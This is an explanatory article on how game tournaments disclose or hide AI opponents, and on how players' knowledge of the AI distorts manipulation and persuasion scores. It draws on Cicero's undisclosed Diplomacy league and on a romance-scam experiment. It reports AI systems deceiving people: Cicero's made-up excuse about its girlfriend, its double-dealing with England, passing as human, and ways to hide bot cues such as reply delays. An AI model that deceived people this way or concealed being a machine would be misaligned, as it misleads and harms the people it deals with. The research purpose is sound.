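# Disclosure and blinding about AI opponents in human-versus-machine game tournaments

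## What players can be told about an AI opponent

In a human-versus-machine game tournament, people and AI systems play against each other, usually on a screen and often with a text chat. A chess move is equally strong whoever makes it, but success in a game of negotiation or bluffing depends heavily on whether the other players believe what they read, and people may believe a machine more or less than they would a person. The organisers of such a game therefore have to decide what to tell the human players. *Disclosure* is what they tell players about whether, and where, an AI is playing. *Blinding* means keeping players from knowing which opponents are AI.

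### Why researchers use these games

Most of the AI players in recent studies are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text to write replies, sometimes joined to a separate program that plans moves. Researchers want to know how well such systems can mislead or steer people, which is hard to measure in everyday conversation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) argues for using Secret Hitler, a game in which a hidden minority tries to pass for loyal members of the majority, because deceptive potential is difficult to quantify in an uncontrolled environment. A board game has a limited set of legal moves, so a researcher can compare what a player said with what the player then did. Games also give every player an objective. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) treat winning as a proxy for successful communication, a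 rough measure but an easy one to record.

A *manipulation score* is any number meant to measure how well a player steers others to its own advantage. The simplest is the share of games won in a role that requires deceit. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) describes a less direct score for the game Mafia. Its researchers asked a language model to identify the deceivers from game transcripts, testing games among AI players and games among people separately. The less often the model is right, the better the deceivers hid.

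*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a persuasion score for the board game Diplomacy. Before each round of negotiation, every human player enters their planned moves. The players then talk and submit their final orders. Suppose Germany plans to sail to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany's final orders send the fleet to Sweden. This counts as persuasion by England because the suggested move is in Germany's final orders but was not in its plan. The success rate is the number of such successes divided by the number of attempts. The score counts a switch to a suggested move even if something else caused it, and it does not distinguish good advice from bad.

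The question of what to tell players about an AI opponent does not arise when no humans play. In the Blood on the Clocktower benchmark that Patel published in November 2026 as *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, for example, AI models are scored on this bluffing game by playing only against each other.

### The games

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling one European power before the First World War. The map holds 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Before each movement turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. An attack on an equally supported defender fails, so a player needs help from others to advance. Agreements are not binding, so a promise of support may be honest or may be meant to set up an attack. Good players build trust over several turns before they decide whether to exploit it.

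Mafia, also known as Werewolf, is shorter and cruder. A few players are secretly mafia and the rest are bystanders, and only the mafia know who is who. Each day everyone discusses who the mafia might be and votes one player out, and each night the mafia eliminate a bystander. The bystanders win if they vote out all the mafia, and the mafia win if they outnumber the bystanders. Players do almost nothing but talk and vote, which makes the game convenient for testing language models.

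In Avalon, a Good team tries to complete quests and an Evil team, whose members know each other, tries to sabotage them. A leader proposes a party for each quest, and all players vote on it. If they approve, the party members vote in secret on whether the quest succeeds, and a single vote to fail is enough to make it fail. Good wins if three of the five quests succeed, and Evil wins if three fail. Between votes, players argue about who caused the last failure. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025), the AI agents played only on the Good side, so their wins are better evidence that they can detect lies than that they can tell them.

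The repeated prisoner's dilemma requires no conversation. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. A player earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Over many rounds, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection, and the measure of interest is how much cooperation a player draws out of its partner. This influence is mild and need not involve deceit. The game is useful because it involves only the players' choices and what each believes about the other.

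### From silence to false labels

In an *undisclosed design*, researchers do not tell players that an AI is in their game. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), students played fifty rounds of a communication game with either another student or the language model GPT-5, and the instructions referred only to a "partner". Students paired with the model first waited for a random time, as if the software were looking for a free human. Undisclosed designs often include such staging. Rahimirad and colleagues had three people and three AI agents in most of their six-seat Avalon games, and three people alone in a computer lab would soon have wondered who the other three players were. The researchers therefore ran two groups at once, so that the six people in the room matched the six players on each screen and could assume they were all in the same game.

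Studies that conceal an AI usually end with a *debriefing*, in which the researchers tell participants what they withheld or misstated. For *Who are you?* (2026), in which an AI impersonated a particular person in a chat, the researchers obtained a separate ethics approval to hide the AI until the debriefing. Before revealing it, they asked participants whether they had suspected an AI.

A general notice gives players slightly more information than those in the Avalon lab had. The website webDiplomacy notifies its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes let people play against AI agents. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered their AI player Cicero in games on the site without explicitly informing the people in those games. A careful reader of the notice knew that AI players existed but had no particular reason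 to expect one in a given game, so the design still counts as undisclosed.

In a *forewarned design*, players know that an AI is or may be playing, but not which player it is. Eckhaus and colleagues told the players in their Mafia games that one of them was an AI agent but did not reveal its character's name. Wongkamjan and colleagues likewise told their Diplomacy players before the start that a computer was playing. Each of those games had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero played the other three to five of the seven powers. Despite the similar warnings, a player who assumed every opponent was a machine would have been right about at least half of them in Diplomacy but wrong about nearly all of them in Mafia.

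Organisers can also tell players the odds of facing an AI. For *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) ran an auction in which both bidders paid their final bids but only the higher bidder won the prize. They told some participants that there was an even chance of facing "human or AI", then drew the opponent at random with those odds, so the statement was true but participants still did not know which they faced.

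A *labelled design* identifies each opponent as human or AI, and the wording again varies. In the same auction experiment, some participants read that they faced "an AI", others "an AI trained to play optimally", and others "an AI trained to imitate humans". A label can also include advice. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) told one group in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that their partner was a bot and that people seem to do better if they treat the bot as a human.

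A *false label* does not match the real opponent. In the main part of their experiment, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues paired 350 people with a human partner and told 180 of them that the partner was a bot. They paired 348 others with a bot and told 160 of them that it was human. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used no AI. Three people bargained over twelve points, and each saw the other two labelled on the screen as Human or AI.

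Researchers use false labels to separate two influences that occur together in an ordinary match. People may treat an AI differently because of how it plays (the *opponent effect*) or because of what someone told them about it (the *information effect*). If every player is human and only the label varies, any difference in behavior between the labels is due to the information effect. Ferraz and Houf separated the two effects without lying by giving the same true description to people who faced different opponents. Both "an opponent" and "human or AI" could refer to a person or either of two programs. This method leaves some combinations of description and opponent untested, because researchers can't truthfully call a program human.

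### Blinding, and where the drug trial stops helping

Blinding comes from medicine. In a drug trial, some patients take the drug and others take a dummy pill that looks the same, and no patient knows which one they are taking. Hopes and fears about the drug are then much the same in both groups, so researchers can credit a difference in outcome to the drug itself. The same reasoning applies to games. If people cannot tell which opponents are machines, their opinions of AI affect human and machine players equally, and the scores reflect how each played.

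Unlike a pill in a blinded drug trial, an AI player in a chat game sends messages, and each one is a clue that it is a machine. The agent in the Mafia games of Eckhaus and colleagues averaged between ten and eleven words per message, while people averaged about four. Developers try to remove such clues. Before sending each message, this agent waited one second per word to match human typing time, and its developers instructed it to write short, informal messages with slang. Rahimirad and colleagues had their agents write like college students, split the output at the ends of sentences and delayed the pieces by five to seven seconds. Some participants still noticed the machines.

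These measures are the counterpart of the matching pill, but they change the player being tested, whereas a sugar coating leaves the drug as it was. An AI that has to write briefly, slowly and in slang may argue worse than it otherwise would, or it may fit in better and so persuade more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues offer a different comparison, with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury cannot see who is playing. A screen works for a violinist because the sound reveals little about the person making it, but in a negotiation the words that make up the performance also reveal who or what is producing them.

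Players also have a reason to identify the AI, whereas a patient gains nothing from spotting a dummy pill. In earlier Diplomacy experiments without dialogue, several players told researchers at Meta, the company behind Cicero, that they had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it.

Blinding in drug trials supports secrecy about AI opponents less than the word "blinding" suggests. Patients ordinarily agree to take part knowing that they may receive a placebo, though they don't know whether they will. Their position is like that of players who are told beforehand that they may face an AI and how likely that is. Players in an undisclosed game don't know that their opponent might be an AI.

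### The Turing test inside the game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game of imitation. In the form now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot do so reliably. Correct answers help the machine only if a person would have given them, so some machines would do better by making mistakes.

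Any undisclosed game with conversation tests whether the machine can pass as human, whether or not the organisers want it to. Players read what the machine writes, and any who become suspicious can question it. If a player recognises the machine, blinding ends for that player mid-game, and the remaining turns measure how people treat an opponent they have recognised as a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues gave two reasons for not informing players. They wanted to see how well Cicero could pass as human, and they said disclosure would get in the way of a fair evaluation.

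A Diplomacy game in which players aren't warned about an AI is an odd version of the Turing test. Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two is a machine and only has to work out which, while a Diplomacy player is busy with the game and may never consider the possibility. Games with a warning are closer to Turing's arrangement, and Eckhaus and colleagues completed it by asking players after each game to name the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, players have almost no evidence to judge by, only their partner's choices and the timing of those choices.

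When players aren't told that an opponent is an AI, its persuasion rate has at least two possible explanations. The AI may have argued well, or it may have argued no better than anyone else but not been recognised as a machine. Telling these apart requires measuring how much less, or more, people trust, help, attack and lie to an opponent once they know or suspect that it is a machine.

The other question is whether players' recognition of the AI is noise in a measurement of manipulation or part of the ability that the researchers set out to measure. If avoiding detection is part of manipulating people well, the low score of an AI that gives itself away is accurate. But if people turn against anything they take for a machine, however well it argues, the AI's score would change with public feeling about AI even if the system stayed the same.

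## How knowledge of the opponent enters a manipulation score

How often an AI persuades people in a game depends on who the opponent is, what the organisers tell the player about the opponent, and what the player believes. Organisers can assign the opponent and the description at random, but they can only influence the belief, because the player also bases it on what the opponent writes and does. Someone who reads "human" on the screen may decide after ten minutes that the label is false, and a player who is told nothing may never consider whether the opponent is an AI.

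### Separating the opponent from the description

Statisticians analyze problems like this using *potential outcomes*, the results that one player would produce under each possible condition. Y(opponent, description) is the result of one encounter, equal to 1 if the opponent persuades the player and 0 if not. With two kinds of opponent and two descriptions, every player has four potential outcomes: Y(human, "human"), Y(human, "AI"), Y(AI, "human") and Y(AI, "AI"). Researchers see only one of the four, because each player has only one first game. But if they assign conditions at random, the groups are alike on average, so each group's average result is an unbiased estimate of the average result if all the players had been in that condition.

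The opponent effect is the average difference between Y(AI, d) and Y(human, d), with the description d held fixed. The information effect is the average difference between Y(o, "AI") and Y(o, "human"), with the opponent o held fixed. The opponent effect may vary with the description, and the information effect may vary with the opponent. For example, an "AI" label may matter little for a machine that players would have spotted anyway, but a great deal for a person nobody would have taken for a machine.

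Suppose that a tournament labels every opponent truthfully, and that people persuade 30% of their partners and the AI persuades 18% (invented numbers). The opponent and the label have both changed, so the 12-point gap is the sum of two differences:

[Y(human, "human") − Y(AI, "human")] + [Y(AI, "human") − Y(AI, "AI")]

The left bracket is an opponent effect and the right bracket is an information effect. Both contain Y(AI, "human"), the result for a machine labeled as human. No player in this tournament faced such a machine. The label would explain the whole gap if the machine would have persuaded 30%, and the machine's play would explain it if the figure were 18%.

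Organisers need to vary both the opponent and its label to estimate the effect of each. If they vary the opponent and say nothing about it, they measure the opponent effect but don't learn what a label would do. Part of that effect also comes from players' beliefs, because a machine's style can reveal what it is and players then treat it as a machine. Organisers who vary only the label, as Godazgar and colleagues did in their all-human bargaining groups, measure the information effect for human play. They can't tell whether the label would hurt a real AI's results more or less. The auction of Ferraz and Houf crosses opponents with descriptions, so it can estimate both effects, but their main statistical model still assumes that a description shifts the outcome by the same amount whoever the opponent is.

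### Recognition as a weight in the score

In an undisclosed game, some players recognise the AI and others don't, and its score averages over both groups. Let r be the recognition rate, the share of players who recognise it. Out of N players, r × N recognise the AI and (1 − r) × N do not. Multiplying each number by the AI's success rate in that group gives the number of successes, and dividing the total by N gives the score:

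observed score = r × (score when recognised) + (1 − r) × (score when not recognised)

The table applies this to three agents. All its numbers are invented.

| Agent | Persuades, if taken for human | Persuades, if recognised | Players who recognise it | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 15% | 20% | 27% |
| Y | 30% | 15% | 80% | 18% |
| Z | 36% | 18% | 90% | 19.8% |

X's observed score is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 30 = 27. Agents X and Y are equally persuasive to players who hold the same belief about their opponent, so the nine-point gap between their scores comes entirely from how often each passes as human. Agent Z is more persuasive than X both when players recognise it as a machine and when they don't, but it scores more than seven points lower because players recognise it more often. Z would match X's score if only half the players recognised it. Anyone who ranks the three by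 observed score alone will wrongly conclude that X is the best persuader.

Human scores also combine results from players who believed their opponent was human with results from players who thought it was a machine. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 ten-minute debates in which participants faced either another person or the language model GPT-4. Afterwards, about three in four of those who had debated the model correctly said it was an AI, but only 52% of those who had debated a person correctly said their opponent was human. If suspicion reduces persuasion, it lowers the human benchmark as well, and the AI looks better by comparison than it would if everyone had recognised their human opponents as human.

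Recognition has no effect on the score if an agent persuades equally well whether or not players recognize it as an AI. This seems to have happened in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, where participants discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief of theirs with an AI. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human expert. Belief fell in every condition, and the size of the fall did not differ significantly depending on what participants were told. There is less reason to expect this in a competitive game, where a player who recognizes the AI may gain by acting against it.

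### Why a guess after the game does not repair the score

Researchers can ask players after the game which opponents they thought were machines and calculate a success rate for each answer, but a difference between the two rates does not establish that recognition caused it. In Salvi and colleagues' data, participants who guessed "AI" had 37.4% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who guessed "human". The researchers warn against concluding that recognition makes an AI more persuasive. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, but persuasion may also have caused the guess, if participants answered "AI" because the arguments were so good.

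There is experimental evidence that what happens in a game can affect a player's guess about whether the opponent is human. *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009) reports experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Participants were more likely to believe that the proposer was human after an unusually bad offer than after an unusually generous one, even when the human proposers had no money at stake. A player betrayed by an AI may therefore guess "human" because of the betrayal, and a researcher who sorts games by players' guesses will then record a successful deception by an unrecognised machine.

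Suppose an AI persuades 30 of 100 players, and players' beliefs about whether their opponent is an AI have no effect on persuasion. Afterwards, 70% of the persuaded players guess "AI" because they think only a machine could have outargued them, and 40% of the others also guess "AI". In total, 21 + 28 = 49 players guess "AI", and the AI persuaded 43% of them. It persuaded only 9 of the 51 who guessed "human", or 18%. Recognizing the AI would therefore appear to more than double its success, even though belief had no effect in this example.

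Sorting players by their guesses would mislead even if every guess accurately reported what the player had believed throughout. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain why using the example of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Pupils who still have little interest in politics after the class are unusually hard to reach, so comparing them with uninterested pupils who never took it is unfair. Similarly, players who guess "human" after facing an AI missed whatever clues it gave and may be a trusting or inattentive group, whereas those who faced a person had no such clues to miss. Randomly assigning opponents made the original groups comparable, and sorting by guess undoes this. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), such a comparison has no causal meaning unless the sorting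 variable would have had the same value under either treatment. Here, each player would have to make the same guess whoever the opponent was.

A common alternative to sorting is to control for the guess in a regression, but this has the same problem. Salvi and colleagues added this control, and their main estimate hardly changed. Without the control, GPT-4 with access to participants' personal details raised the odds of agreement by 81.2% relative to ordinary human debates; with it, the increase was 70.2%. They concluded that beliefs about the opponent were not enough to explain the result. They may well be right, but Montgomery and colleagues show that this kind of control can bias an estimate in either direction and by any amount, so the small change is weak evidence for that conclusion.

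Excluding participants based on their answers after the game is another version of the same mistake. After ten rounds of bargaining, Godazgar and colleagues asked players to identify their opponents' labels and excluded those who got them wrong. This is harmless if the same people would have failed under any labels, but if some labels were easier to forget than others, the remaining groups are no longer quite comparable. Montgomery and colleagues found sorting, controls or exclusions of this general kind in 35 of 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals.

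Asking earlier also has a drawback, because the question "Do you think one of your opponents is an AI?" suggests the possibility to players and, in an undisclosed design, reveals what the organisers were withholding. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse this trade-off for experiments in general. They compare asking before the treatment, asking after it, and randomising when each participant answers, and they calculate limits on how much either bias could have changed the result. Game organisers could similarly pause a random half of their games to ask the question, which would at least show how much asking it changes play.

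### Random labels as an instrument for belief

A random label avoids reverse causation, because nothing that happens in the game can affect which label a player received at the start. Economists call such a label an *instrument*, meaning something researchers can assign at random and use to learn about the effect of something they cannot assign. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) describes a chain in which the random draw determines what people read, what they read shifts their beliefs, and their beliefs change what they do.

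Suppose researchers label one AI "human" for half the players and "AI" for the other half (again with invented numbers). Under the "human" label, 30% of players take it for a machine, and it persuades 25.5%. Under the "AI" label, 80% take it for a machine, and it persuades 18%. The "AI" label lowered persuasion by 7.5 percentage points and changed the beliefs of half the players, so the effect of believing that the opponent is an AI is 7.5 ÷ 0.5 = 15 points. This equals the gap between 30% and 15% in the rows for X and Y, but the calculation doesn't require sorting players by their guess.

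Researchers need four assumptions for this step, which Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out for experiments that vary a description:

- Chance alone decides who gets which label.
- One participant's label has no influence on another participant's behaviour.
- The label changes some people's beliefs, and nobody's in the opposite direction from the one intended.
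- The label affects behaviour only by changing the belief in question, a condition known as the *exclusion restriction*.

The exclusion restriction is the most problematic assumption. Dafoe and colleagues found that readers who learn that a country is "a democracy" also change their beliefs about where it is. Similarly, a player who reads "AI" may infer that the opponent is highly skilled, has no use for the prize money, or is what the researchers really want to study, and any of these inferences could change how the player behaves. Vilfort and Zhang (2023) point out in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* that an emotional reaction to the information also violates the restriction if it affects behaviour directly. For example, a player might feel insulted at being paired with a machine and stop cooperating.

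In Ferraz and Houf's auction, descriptions that mentioned a human changed the bidding, yet 61.4% of the people told outright that they faced a human guessed afterwards that it had been an AI. This gives some cause for concern, because a label that works only if people believe it should have little effect on those who don't. However, they guessed after thirty rounds, and some may have believed the label when they made their early bids.

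Researchers can look for violations with placebo tests, which check whether a label has shifted beliefs it should not have affected. Dafoe and colleagues also tried to prevent these shifts. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Spelling out background details worked for those details and closely related ones, but not for others. Even if organisers told every player how strong the opponent is and who receives its winnings, players could still draw other conclusions from the word "AI".

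Someone deciding whether to label a negotiating bot needs to know the label's whole effect, including the irritation and the assumptions about skill it causes. This is the information effect, and the simple difference in scores between randomly labelled groups measures it without any exclusion restriction. A researcher needs the restriction to estimate the effect of the belief alone, for instance to fill in the recognised and unrecognised scores in the mixture formula. That estimate also requires an accurate measure of what players believed during the game, so the problem of when to ask them applies here too.

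Even if the label is a sound instrument, it is informative only about players whose beliefs it changes, not about those who would have spotted the machine under any label. When belief is a matter of degree, the usual estimate gives most weight to the people whose beliefs moved furthest, and Balla-Elliott found that their behaviour often depended least on the belief. In five of the six published experiments he reanalysed, the average effect was larger than the standard estimate, in several cases more than twice as large. He suggests that people who care about a fact have usually informed themselves already. If something similar holds in games, the players who would react most strongly to an AI are already studying its messages for clues, and a label experiment will understate the effect of recognising the AI.

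### When one player warns the others

The assumption that one player's label does not influence another player fails in a group whose members can talk, because one player who recognises the AI can tell everyone else. The assumption is reasonable for two strangers in a single chat.

Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, recorded students identifying AI opponents in a debating game that had not disclosed them. Students spent an hour in private one-to-one chats, trying to win one another over to a view on which diet best balances nutrition and climate. In 17 mixed games, AI agents held three of the six seats. Fourteen students, across nine of these games, identified an agent. Accusations came up in 21 conversations with agents and in seven between two humans, where some students passed on what they had found. This information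 did not always spread, since 13 other students in the same nine games identified nobody. The researchers found the accusations by searching messages for words such as "bot" and "ChatGPT", so the count omits students who kept their suspicions to themselves.

A warning from one player to the others raises the recognition rate even though the agent hasn't changed. Suppose each of five players independently has a 20% chance of spotting agent X. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If that player immediately warns the other four and they believe the warning, the average recognition rate rises from 20% to 67%, and X's score drops from 27% to about 20%. The same agent therefore scores lower in a group than in separate two-person chats, and a recognition rate measured in one format does not apply to the other.

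Warnings also reduce how much researchers can learn from the data. If a warning always reaches the whole group, all five players in a group end up with the same belief, so a hundred players in twenty groups provide only twenty independent observations of whether people recognise the AI. Researchers who treat the players as independent will report far too much certainty. They can avoid this by giving everyone in a game the same information, assigning that information to whole games at random and treating the game as the unit of analysis. This takes many more games, and tournaments are expensive to run.

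### Confound or component

Flamino and colleagues chose not to tell students about the agents because they thought people would discount the arguments of a player they knew to be an AI, which would distort every measure of its ability to debate. This reasoning treats players' knowledge of the machine as a confound. Concealment did not remove that confound from their own games, since more than a quarter of the students in the mixed games identified an agent. Students were also far less likely to change their minds after talking to an agent than after talking to a person, but that difference combines the effect of the agents' weaker arguments with any effect of recognition or unspoken suspicion.

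The opposing view is that an AI that passes as human has already created one false belief, and that its later successes depend on that belief. Fraud is the clearest case. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which someone builds an emotional bond with a victim over weeks of messages and then steers them towards a fake investment. They told 22 participants that they would chat with two people for a week, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) complied with the AI's request and about four (18%) with the human's. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better.

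Correcting that 46% for the participants' failure to recognise the machine would make little sense, since a scam of this kind depends on the victim believing the person is real. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants could say which. They had noticed oddities during the week and explained them away. Warning them beforehand would have put them on their guard from the first day, unlike real victims.

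Not disclosing the AI in a laboratory study does inflate its manipulation score in one way. Gressel and colleagues told participants that both partners were people, so the researchers had done part of the deceiving before the AI sent a message. A scammer on a dating site has a similar advantage because people there expect to meet people. An AI has much less of this advantage in an online game where everyone knows that bots are common. An undisclosed score is therefore a fair estimate of covert harm only where people would start with about the same expectations as the players did.

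For disclosed uses, such as a sales assistant or a companion app that openly presents itself as an AI, the relevant score is the one an agent gets when people recognise it as an AI. Agent Z leads on that measure with 18%, against 15% for X and Y, although X has by far the highest observed score. Disclosure doesn't necessarily make an AI harmless, however. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people saw either no label or one of three warnings about an AI that flatters its users. A plain statement that the system was an AI made no significant difference to how people saw it. More explicit warnings made it seem less objective but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. Hiding the AI to measure this kind of influence would mainly add a test of whether it can pass as human, which a disclosed product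 never has to do.

So the same quantity is a component of manipulation when the feared use is covert and a confound when that use is disclosed. Even for covert use, the observed score is poor evidence of safety if players recognise the AI by a feature that is easy to change. Suppose nine in ten players recognise agent Z because it replies within a second. If a scammer adds a delay that reduces recognition to 20%, Z will persuade 32.4% of people, well ahead of X, even though its arguments are no better.

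## Tournaments in which players were not told

The best-known undisclosed tournament took place in 2022, when Meta entered Cicero in an online Diplomacy league without telling the other players. The league ended seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few players had reason to expect a machine that could negotiate in chat. Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by present standards. The case is still useful for its method because Meta published its reasons for hiding the AI along with detailed results.

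### Forty games of blitz Diplomacy

Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, it sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play, or about 130 a game. These were "blitz" games, with five minutes for each round of negotiation and a limit of two hours per game. Meta said on Reddit, through its MetaAI_Official account, that active members of the online Diplomacy community had organized the league. The players included newcomers and people who had done well in other tournaments.

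Play stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Cicero averaged 25.8%, about 1.8 times an equal share among seven players (14.3%). Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, less than half Cicero's score, but this comparison slightly overstates its performance because the shares in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's high score lowered theirs. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament held within the league.

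The only disclosure to the league's players was webDiplomacy's general notice about AI research. The site also hid usernames during play, so a player who found an opponent odd could not watch for the same account in the next game.

Regular users did not necessarily know when researchers had tested a bot on the site. In the forum post *Paper about webdiplomacy bots*, CptMike (2020) described finding an article that ranked a bot 23rd among 1,128 human players on the site. CptMike had been a member since 2017 and did not remember any such contest.

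### Why Meta kept quiet

Meta did not tell players about Cicero because it wanted to see whether the agent could pass as human and because it thought disclosure would distort the result. Bakhtin and colleagues expected that players who knew about the agent would try to identify it and would then be "biased towards or against cooperating with it", especially in a study set up to compare people with AI. Since a Diplomacy player can hardly advance without allies, even a mild reluctance to work with a machine could have seriously hurt Cicero's results. Players who were curious about the machine or expected it to be reliable might have helped it instead.

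The evidence was comments from players who had hunted the agent in the earlier games without dialogue. The comments show that some people wanted to hunt the machine, but not how many did or how much the hunting hurt the agent's score. Players also often failed to tell the agent from the humans, so many of their attacks may have hit other humans instead.

An agent can still do well when players have been warned about it. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, one of Cicero's developers described a 200-game tournament without dialogue, held in January 2022. The players knew that one participant in each game was a bot, but the bot, Diplodocus, still finished first. Cicero would probably have been easier to identify, because its opponents could examine more than a hundred of its messages per game.

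Mowshowitz argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* that hiding the bots gave them an advantage. In his view, a bot keeps playing for its own best interests after another player betrays it. If the other players knew this, they would betray it too, since they would have less revenge to fear. Cicero's design gives this argument some support, because Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

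If Mowshowitz is right, not telling players about Cicero kept them from exploiting its habits as well as from acting on prejudice. A player who refuses to deal with any machine is biased, but one who learns that a particular opponent rarely holds a grudge, and exploits this, is playing well. Chess players study their opponents' past games for the same purpose. Meta's design removed both influences, so the league result cannot be taken as Cicero's score against unprejudiced opponents who understood what they were facing. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), a blog comment, raised this point in the month Meta announced Cicero and suggested repeating the study with an explicit alert to see whether good players would find weaknesses to exploit.

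### One suspicion among 82 players

No message sent during the 40 games indicated that a player believed they were playing with an AI. Only one player said they suspected that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, in chat after a game, and this did not lead other players in the league to detect Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that it had passed as human with 82 different people.

Counting the suspicions that players wrote down is a weak test of blinding because players may not write down every suspicion. Someone with five minutes to negotiate with six others has little time to discuss whether one of them is a machine. Accusing someone of being a bot could also offend a human whose help the player needs. A player who is sure they have found the machine may prefer to exploit it quietly.

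The estimated recognition rate depends heavily on how willing players were to speak. If r is again the recognition rate, and v is the share of players recognising Cicero who mentioned it in chat, then the share of all players who mentioned it is r × v. In the league this was 1 in 82, or 1.2%. If half of those who recognised a machine mentioned it, r was about 2.4%. If only one in twenty did, r was about 24%. The league provides no estimate of v, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

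Some evidence favours the lower figures. Eighteen of the 82 players faced Cicero in at least five games, two of them in eleven, and these 18 filled more than half of the seats opposite it. If Cicero had been easy to recognise as an AI, players with this much exposure would probably have made more than one remark about it. But they did not know that they were facing the same opponent again, and hidden usernames made it hard to connect strange messages from different games.

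Cicero's developers also took steps to hide its oddities. A set of 16 classifiers, programs trained to spot corrupted or nonsensical messages, rejected more than half of the messages it generated in live games. A separate program decided whether to write to a player, partly because an unnatural rhythm of messages could reveal a machine. Some contradictions still got through, but Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that these aroused little suspicion because players were in a hurry and humans make similar mistakes. They expected formats with longer negotiations to be harder for an AI. Mowshowitz also thought that the five-minute turns favoured Cicero, because it could give detailed answers to six people at once. The short turns may therefore have raised its score both by handicapping its opponents and by making it harder to recognise.

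Bakhtin and colleagues debriefed players only after the whole experiment, so a player who met Cicero in August could meet it again in October without knowing what it was. Telling people after each game would have ended the blinding for everyone who played again. At the debriefing, the researchers informed all participants, offered them ways to get in touch and asked for consent to publish their conversations with the agent. They asked for consent to publication but not to participation, which is a separate ethical problem. The published conversations are also limited evidence of how suspicious players were, because those who felt cheated may have been the least willing to share theirs.

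The best time to ask every player which opponents, if any, had seemed like machines was just before the debriefing. *Who are you?* asked its participants about suspicion at this point. The answers would still have mixed real recognition with hindsight, but they would have included those of players who had kept quiet.

### The girlfriend on the phone

During one game, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes. When Cicero came back, a human player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) calls this a bald-faced lie and suggests that it may have helped Cicero by increasing the other player's trust in it as an apparent human with a girlfriend.

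Cicero probably did not plan this excuse as a trick. Its planning program controlled what it said about moves, but its small talk came from a language model trained on almost 13 million messages from human players, who often mention their private lives. Its developers knew that it made up personal details, so they blocked about a hundred words and phrases that tended to appear with them, including "timezone" and "previous game". This filter stopped ten of 1,330 candidate messages sampled from the first 15 league games. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they do not require intent. A single excuse is hard to call systematic, but the developers needed a filter because false personal details kept appearing.

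Unlike most lies in Diplomacy, a lie about being human works only if the other player doesn't know they are dealing with an AI. Park and colleagues also describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend England there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. England might have believed the same promise from a known machine, since it concerned moves on the board, but nobody would believe a known machine that claimed to be on the phone with its girlfriend. Not telling players about an AI therefore lets it use a type of deception that would otherwise fail, and any advantage it gains this way becomes part of its score.

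The size of that advantage is unknown because nobody measured the other player's trust before and after the message. Park and colleagues say only that the message may have increased it. A person's silence also needs little explanation, so the player might have been satisfied with any excuse, or with none. The message is better evidence of what concealment makes possible than of how much it contributed to Cicero's results.

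Trust gained through conversation also seems to account for only part of Cicero's league score. One sign of successful negotiation is a coordinated support, where one player backs another's move and the other player actually makes it. Cicero averaged 2.6 of these per game, compared with about 2.1 under the orders it would have given before any talk each turn. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5. Cicero still scored about twice as much as they did, which suggests that much of its 25.8% score came from tactical skill and that the score does not measure manipulation alone.

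### Hidden teammates in Avalon

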